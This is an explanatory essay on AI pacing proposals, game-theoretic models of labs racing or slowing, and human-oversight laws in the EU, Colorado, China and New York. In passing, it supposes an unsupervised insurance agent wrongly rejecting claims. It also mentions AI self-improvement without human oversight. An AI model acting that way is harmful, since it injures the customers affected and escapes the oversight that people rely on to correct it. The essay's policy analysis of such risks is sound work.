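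Companies also calculate perplexity differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split a word into many more of them, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total prediction error of 70 units. If one splits the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second would look more advanced and reach a fixed limit first. Measuring the error per letter would remove this difference but would not address Kaplan's objections.

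Regulators could limit the computing power a company spends on improving capabilities instead. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work toward such a limit than too little, because they expect companies to adjust or relabel their work to avoid it. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but the company then couldn't use computing power beyond the limit for safety research.

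### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh responded to the September essay with a model of when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, less than 1.

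Disaster is possible when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that has reached the threshold can avoid the risk by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises, at speed *g* (pacing), or it can advance at full speed (racing).

Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. The profits of two equally capable firms grow at *α* − *β* if both race, but at only *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace.

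To compare the two, suppose the risk is a constant *λ* a year whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth:

- Both race: 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))
- Both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth more than racing when *λ* is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.1, the cutoff is 5 percent a year. With these values and a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years of profit when the risk *λ* is 2 percent and 7.7 years when it is 8 percent.

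If the risk rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising risk. The firms count only lost profits as a cost and ignore harm to the rest of the world.

### When firms race, when they pace and when either can happen

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. The 5 percent cutoff for the joint comparison also turns out to be the point above which pacing can be an equilibrium. Racing stops being one at a different cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, this second cutoff is 15 percent, and there are three regions:

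| Effective hazard | What can happen when the firms start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race, and lasting pacing is impossible |
| 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above 15% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

Below 5 percent, pacing can't last because either firm can do better by racing. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same disaster risk as if both raced, and it earns at least as much.

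The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that drops from full speed to *g* loses (1 − *g*)*α* of growth from its own progress. It regains (1 − *g*)*β* only if its rival slows too, since a slower rival takes less of its business. Slowing alone also lowers the risk only while the firm is ahead, because the more capable firm determines the level of risk.

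In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In an example with different numbers, Fudenberg and Koh start a leading firm on the threshold with its rival slightly behind. If both firms race, the leader's future is worth 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit. If the leader slows until the rival catches up, its future is worth about 0.370 if the rival then joins it in pacing, but only 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race as well. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to follow.

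Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patience all favor pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example lowers the two cutoffs from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. But even firms following the pacing strategy may race if they start far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth while leaving them exposed to disaster. If today's companies are already in that position, the model gives less reason to expect voluntary restraint.

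### When a rival's progress is hidden

These results assume that each firm can see what the other is doing. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a capability stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before its rival finds out and starts racing.

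For the earlier example, with *g* at 0.5, *α* at 0.3, *β* at 0.2, a discount rate of 15 percent and a constant risk above the threshold, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can still survive:

| Risk while above the threshold | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | About 3 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

In this invented example, secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Delays of a few months would be harmless at a risk of 8 percent. However, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium for the version with hidden capabilities, and under that definition racing by both firms is always a possible equilibrium, even when the risk is high.

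Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, which makes them more important than their small direct effect on speed suggests. But they help rivals trust each other only if the rivals learn something from the findings. METR, an outside evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a sensible reason for a company in a race, but the redactions leave rivals with less evidence of whether Anthropic is slowing down. An evaluator could reduce this conflict between secrecy and trust by reporting only whether a company is within an agreed limit.

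### How much the race speeds things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of rivalry among three labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

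One model uses assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario, in which racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Because the 18 months and 75 percent are assumptions, they don't measure how dangerous the real race is.

Such a common rule would have to be extremely strict. Halving the share of computing power spent on research, from 50 to 25 percent, only delays the end of the takeoff period from month 18 to month 22.1, because total computing power doubles every six months. By the formula in Gan, delaying it to month 69 requires cutting the share to less than 0.1 percent, a limit far stricter than any of Anthropic's voluntary steps.

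Gan separates two reasons why labs go too fast. Each lab counts only the danger to its own stake, and each hopes to win the prize by finishing first. If the contest for the prize is removed first, over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. The contest's share of the gap, averaged over removing it first and removing it second, is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

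These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because Gan sets the importance of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. Any speed the other forces can't explain therefore counts as an effect of the contest. No value for the contest's importance produces the assumed spending if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.

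In both models, common restraint is better when the danger is high, but the models differ on what one company can achieve alone. In Fudenberg and Koh, firms watch each other and can change speed, so a leader that slows down may persuade its rival to follow. In Gan, each lab sticks to one research share. When one lab adopts the cautious share, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would if all of them adopted it. Real companies can react to each other, but not instantly, because building data centers and training models takes time.

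Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Spending more on safety would still reduce the risk. In the model, the chance of catastrophe while racing falls from 75 to 53.6 percent if every lab spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety.

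In Gan's model, each lab races harder when it has more competitors, if the total danger at a given research share doesn't rise with the number of competitors. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) similarly found that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. Companies in their model decide only once, so the model can't show whether one company's restraint would spread to others.

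Publishing every discovery immediately would also slow the labs in Gan's model, because none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign competitors could use the published findings. The result still supports the conclusion about hidden capabilities, because secrecy makes racing more attractive in both models.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

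Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, which could occur only if the player won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development half the time would face a 30 percent risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction, and the 60 and 90 percent groups barely differed.

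The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

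This second effect was weaker than the study's title suggests. It was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for players' first choices, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. It also depended on the player's previous choice, as being ahead did not clearly make players safer if they had chosen unsafe development in the round before. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone bases a policy on them.

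The experiment also differs from the models in that a reckless player endangered only their own winnings. Every participant played under the same competitive rules, so there was no group without a rival to show how much competition itself mattered. The tendency to copy fits the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh, where firms do best to match each other. It suggests that one company's visible shortcut could spread quickly, and perhaps one company's restraint could too.

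### What a binding rule would add

The value of a rule depends on how much risk the firms themselves face. Where that risk is low, both earn more by racing than by slowing down. A rule would then make them act against their own interests, and would have to be justified by the harm to everyone else. The firms would also have a reason to lobby against it.

In the middle region, both firms would prefer pacing but may not expect it of each other. A rule can change those expectations. How much enforcement this takes can be worked out by adding a regulator to the earlier example. Suppose a firm above the safety threshold faces some chance each year that the regulator closes it for good. (For simplicity, this ignores what its rival would gain from the closure.)

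| Disaster risk | Chance of closure needed if each expects the other to obey | Chance needed if each expects the other to race forever |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2% a year | 15% a year |
| 8% | None | 15% |

If the disaster risk is 3 percent, the chance of closure makes up the 2 percentage points between that risk and the 5 percent cutoff. Firms that trust each other don't need a penalty when the risk is 8 percent. But a firm that is level with a rival it expects to race can't lower the risk by slowing down alone, so the threat of closure has to outweigh the full 15 percent of growth it would give up.

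Like the fines in the game between two firms that supervise agents, the rule needs much less enforcement if companies believe in it. A regulator should therefore check compliance closely at the start.

Companies may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the yearly risk at 3 percent and another at 10, only the second prefers joint pacing to racing, even if both would keep a promise. A binding rule could hold the first company back, but a voluntary understanding probably couldn't. Where the risk is high, a rule would mainly protect against secrecy and mistakes, since firms that could see what the others were doing would have a strong reason to avoid an endless race even without a rule.

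### Whether the leading companies want protection

Leading companies may ask for rules because rules would keep out new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

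Some of the evidence supports this suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Audits and evaluators also have fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. And if more competitors make a race faster, as Gan's results suggest, a company could cite safety to defend a market with only a few firms. OpenAI itself counts competition as a protection against concentrated power.

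The reply is that the proposed rules would also bind the companies asking for them. Amodei acknowledges that competition can drive a race to the bottom but hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which customers and job applicants reward responsible companies and rivals copy them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed in most areas, and that he opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits. An established company seeking only protection would have little reason to accept either condition.

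The design of a limit is better evidence of whom it would protect than its supporters' motives are. Suppose a leading firm has a capability of 10 and its rival 8, and *α* and *β* are 0.3 and 0.2 as before. The leader earns about 2.7 times as much as its rival. A rule that lets each firm advance by at most 0.5 a year preserves the gap and the leader's advantage. If the rule instead stops both firms at 11, the rival can catch up, and the two then earn the same.

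OpenAI's proposed limits apply to how capable a model is. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would mostly delay the leader. Limits on each company's rate of progress would be better for the leader unless followers were exempt. Legislators could therefore accept a leading company's support, as Congress accepted northern employers' support in 1938, but choose limits that let smaller rivals catch up.

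### From development speed to supervision

The pacing proposals also concern human oversight inside AI companies. A waiting period keeps a company's newest model out of the research that produces its successor, and Kaplan wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people and systems oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Publishing the oversight measure could help companies judge whether rivals are cutting supervision to move faster.

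The comparison is weaker for companies that only use agents, such as insurers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so each has a reason to care how the other behaves. But an insurer whose unsupervised agent wrongly rejects claims mostly harms its own customers. Its rivals may even gain from the scandal, unless the public loses trust in the whole industry.

If most of the harm falls on customers and few of them notice, the shared risk to the insurers is small. This corresponds to the region below the lower cutoff, where firms race and neither wants to stop. The insurers would be unlikely to ask for a rule, and a rule that only reassured each insurer about what the others would do would not be enough.

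## Oversight requirements postponed and rewritten: the European Union and Colorado

Rival insurers are unlikely to ask for a rule on human oversight, so a government that wants one has to impose it. The European Union and Colorado each passed such a rule in 2024, but neither had taken effect by early December 2026. The EU has postponed its main oversight requirements to December 2027. Colorado delayed its law and then replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both governments look as if they loosened their rules to compete for business, but late technical standards, a lawsuit and pressure from Washington could also explain the changes.

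### What Article 14 lets an overseer do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (the current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*). It binds the provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name. A firm that builds a recruiting agent on another company's general model is therefore the provider of that agent.

The first paragraph requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include data governance,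 record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. The third paragraph requires stronger oversight for riskier or more autonomous systems. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
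- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The provider has to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". The fifth paragraph is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

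Outside that case, Article 14 requires that oversight be possible but does not set how much of it must happen. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits a reviewer's workload or sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. If an employer has one recruiter approve 2,000 of a recruiting agent's rejections in an eight-hour day, the recruiter has about 14 seconds for each. If the agent has a clear display and a working stop button, its provider may still have complied fully with Article 14. Whether the employer has broken Article 26 depends on how regulators interpret "necessary support".

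### Which agents the article covers

High-risk systems fall into two groups. One covers listed uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The other covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't mention agents, so an agent is covered only if its use is classed as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants normally would be covered, but a coding agent or one that files an employee's travel expenses wouldn't. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of claims, so an insurer could probably let an agent reject claims without any duty under Article 14.

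A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the system's use is on the list. It must then register the system and document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "Agentic AI" in an annex, among the technologies that testing bodies refer to when they apply for official recognition. The entry concerns which systems a body is qualified to assess and doesn't classify any agent as high-risk.

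### From August 2026 to December 2027

The amendment was part of the simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards or guidance were available, with a latest possible date. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this in favor of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

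| | Listed uses | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after standards or guidance are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after, by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Final start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have started to apply. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

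The official reasons for the delay are that standards were late, member states were slow to set up the authorities and testing arrangements, and compliance would have cost more than expected. These are good reasons for some delay, because Article 14 is vague. A provider can presume that it complies if it follows an official standard, but without one it has to guess what "effectively overseen" means. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights.

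The European Union maintains that the changes don't reduce protection. That is hard to accept for systems that reach the market during the delay. A system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold is enough to exempt every later unit of the same model. A company that sells its first recruiting agent on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 14. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

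Companies update agents often, so the exemption may be short-lived. How long it lasts depends largely on whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change. If it does, some providers may put off improvements to keep the exemption.

The package also weakened a duty that applied to ordinary agents. Since February 2025, companies had to try to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support this understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

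Other changes were stricter. The EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems built on a model developed within the provider's own corporate group. The office can inspect premises and impose fines. For those systems, a company can no longer gain much by choosing a country with a lenient regulator, which is how the Delaware effect could have returned.

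### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 Act covered AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. If such a system contributed to a decision against someone, the deployer had to explain why, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. The appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was against the person's interests, for example because the delay could endanger them.

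Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The state postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the law in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he wouldn't enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that x.AI's case could still delay the new law.

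| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but other discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk-management program and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Human review after an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Definition of human review | None | Detailed |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the first of these changes. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describe the second.

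The new law is clearer about what human review must involve but weaker about when a company must provide it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output and not simply default to that output. This definition is better than Article 14's, and other legislatures could copy it.

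But a company owes this review only when a person asks for it after an adverse decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the 2024 wording, a lender couldn't refuse a review just because it was expensive, but now it might. If regulators judge what is reasonable by what similar companies do, the standard could fall as the industry's practices get worse. A lender whose rivals offer no reviews could argue that paying for them would put it at a disadvantage, which is the problem a minimum standard is supposed to solve.

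The law also requires developers to tell deployers how to monitor the system and how to carry out human review where it applies. A contract generally can't protect either company from paying for its own unlawful discrimination. These rules limit how far a developer can leave safety to its customers, but they require it to supply only information, not, for example, a display that makes errors easier to spot.

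Colorado's new law treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate state law on their use of algorithms, so their customers don't get the new law's right to human review of a rejected claim. Many health care organizations are largely exempt too. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, criticizes such exemptions and points out that people can't sue under the new law.

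The attorney general enforces the law, and the department received $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimated need for 0.4 of an extra employee, or about 16 hours a week. Until 2030, a company that breaks the law usually gets 60 days to correct the problem before the attorney general can sue. In the two-firm game, this grace period reduces the expected penalty for a first violation to almost nothing, even if detection is certain. The attorney general can skip it only after showing that a violation was knowing or repeated.

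### Whether rivals' laxer rules caused the changes

Competition for business came up in the debate over Colorado's first law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected the law to make companies avoid doing business in the state.

Colorado's law applied according to where the affected people lived, so a company would have gained little by moving its head office out of Denver. Employers could have avoided the law more easily by not hiring Coloradans. When Colorado began requiring pay ranges in job advertisements in 2021, some national employers advertised remote jobs that excluded the state's residents. Legislators may also respond to a threat that companies would never carry out, as the government's lawyers said about child labor laws in 1918.

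When Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act, he called for revisions before it took effect. He worried that a patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation and competition, and preferred a national approach. According to EPIC, he also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have blocked state rules without setting a federal minimum in their place. He therefore probably doubted the value of strict rules themselves, rather than only fearing that Colorado would act alone.

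Goodwin connects Colorado's rewrite to federal pressure and to the EU's May 2026 political agreement on a delay. That agreement can't have had much influence, since legislators introduced Colorado's bill about a week before it. Federal pressure fits the timing better, because the Trump administration had issued an executive order against state AI laws, and Colorado's was a prime target. But CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working on revisions since 2024. Local objections and lobbying seem to have started the process, while the lawsuit and federal pressure made it harder to leave the old law in place.

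One recital in the EU's amendment mentions the aim of enhancing competitiveness, but none names a rival government. Competitive pressure is easier to see outside the legal text. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an April 2025 Commission plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, and US Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

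The late standards would have justified a delay even without foreign competition. But they don't fully explain the final dates, which are the latest the Commission had proposed and won't move earlier if the standards are ready sooner. Parliament and the Council may simply have wanted certainty, and fixed dates also prevent the Commission from deciding when the rules start. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence of a race to the bottom.

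### Whether loosening the rules pays

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments gain little by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He says a lead in AI doesn't last, and points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. He also argues that good regulation costs less than its opponents believe and can encourage innovation, and that weaker rules make every country less secure because dangerous capabilities spread to adversaries and criminals.

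AI's rapid spread only partly supports Abiri's argument. It makes a short lead worth less, but it also means that a country that slows down for a few months can lose its place sooner. On costs, Abiri relies largely on evidence from environmental regulation. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness, which agrees with the evidence on where US factories locate. But a rule that requires people's time could cost an AI company relatively more than a filter costs a factory.

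The parts of the argument also call for different remedies. A government that gains nothing by loosening its rules isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. It should keep those rules whatever other governments do, and persuading it of this matters more than a treaty. But if each country gains a little by loosening its rules while endangering all the others, persuasion won't be enough, and governments have to bind each other. Abiri's title, which echoes nuclear deterrence, fits the second situation better.

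The opposing case is that strict rules send investment elsewhere. In 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides better evidence. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused data. Still, a strict rule can reduce what companies offer even if none of them relocate.

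Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold study regulatory arbitrage in AI, where companies exploit differences between countries' rules. According to Abiri's summary of their 2025 article, they expect mostly fragmented rules with occasional harmonization, and warn against a race to the bottom. A company can avoid the oversight duties in Europe and Colorado mainly by not offering a product there or, in Europe, by launching it before the deadline.

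The race with China is also a poor reason to weaken these duties. They mostly apply to decisions such as whether someone gets a job or a loan, and having a recruiter look again at a rejected application doesn't slow the training of a frontier model.

### China's three levels of decision

China is regulating agents while it competes. On 8 May 2026 three agencies, led by the internet regulator, issued a policy on AI agents. The policy, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, distinguishes three kinds of decision: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those that the agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself and the final say over those decisions.

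The policy calls for clear boundaries between the three but doesn't define them. For example, it doesn't specify whether an agent may make a payment or delete a file without asking. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require registration, testing and recalls. Office and entertainment agents will mostly face self-assessment and industry rules.

This weakens the claim that any oversight requirement would hand the market to China, but the policy isn't yet a strict minimum standard. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls it implementation guidelines, and much of the text promotes using agents across the economy. Geopolitechs summarizes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way.

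The policy addresses agents directly, whereas Article 14 and Colorado's law cover them only in certain uses. If a later Chinese rule lists payments among the decisions that need authorization, companies selling payment agents in China will have to add an approval step that neither the EU nor Colorado requires.

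## Token human review: New York City's hiring law and Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, whereas two older laws apply or not depending on how much a person is involved. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone. A company can avoid either law by giving a person a large enough part in the decision, so it has a reason to look for the smallest part that qualifies.

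### Who decides whether Local Law 144 applies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no particular action if the results are bad, though other laws prohibit discrimination.

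DCWP's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, including a person's. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, objected that the proposed rules were narrower than the law's own definition.

Suppose software scores 1,000 applicants and a recruiter picks 50 to interview. If the recruiter gives the score a weight of 30 percent and experience and education 35 percent each, the law doesn't apply. If the recruiter opens only the 50 applications with the highest scores, the law does apply, because the score alone has eliminated the other 950 and DCWP counts screening as an employment decision. But each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, so two employers can use the same software and reach opposite conclusions, and a rejected applicant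 has no way to check either one.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for the required documents in the fall of 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Nobody can calculate a violation rate from these figures, because an employer without a published audit may use no such software, may have judged its software to be outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using the software for jobs in New York but kept using it elsewhere. Some employers stated on their websites that they didn't rely solely on such software, but that alone doesn't exempt them from the law.

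The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. But by November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could still find only 44 public reports, and audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

The published results also look too good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.7. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but US discrimination law has a rule of thumb of 0.8, and only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* fell below it. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. An employer with a bad result has a motive to withhold it, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for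 each violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more.

The city did little to find evasion. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. The department received only two complaints about such tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026), but the low number is weak evidence of compliance because applicants seldom know why they were rejected.

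Enforcement may now improve. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Employers can still decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, which would prevent employers from avoiding the law by adding a nominal human decision-maker.

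### The European rule and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. It must then generally let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender can try to avoid these duties by having an employee confirm each refusal by the software, which may cost less than handling the appeals.

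European data protection regulators foresaw this. Under guidelines they revised in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Authority is fairly easy to document, but an inspector has to study individual cases to learn whether the reviewer considered the data.

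The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that SCHUFA's scoring is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Otherwise SCHUFA could say it had only prepared the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't exempt SCHUFA from Article 22. The ruling also places duties on the company that produces the score, whereas Local Law 144 makes only the employer responsible for the audit.

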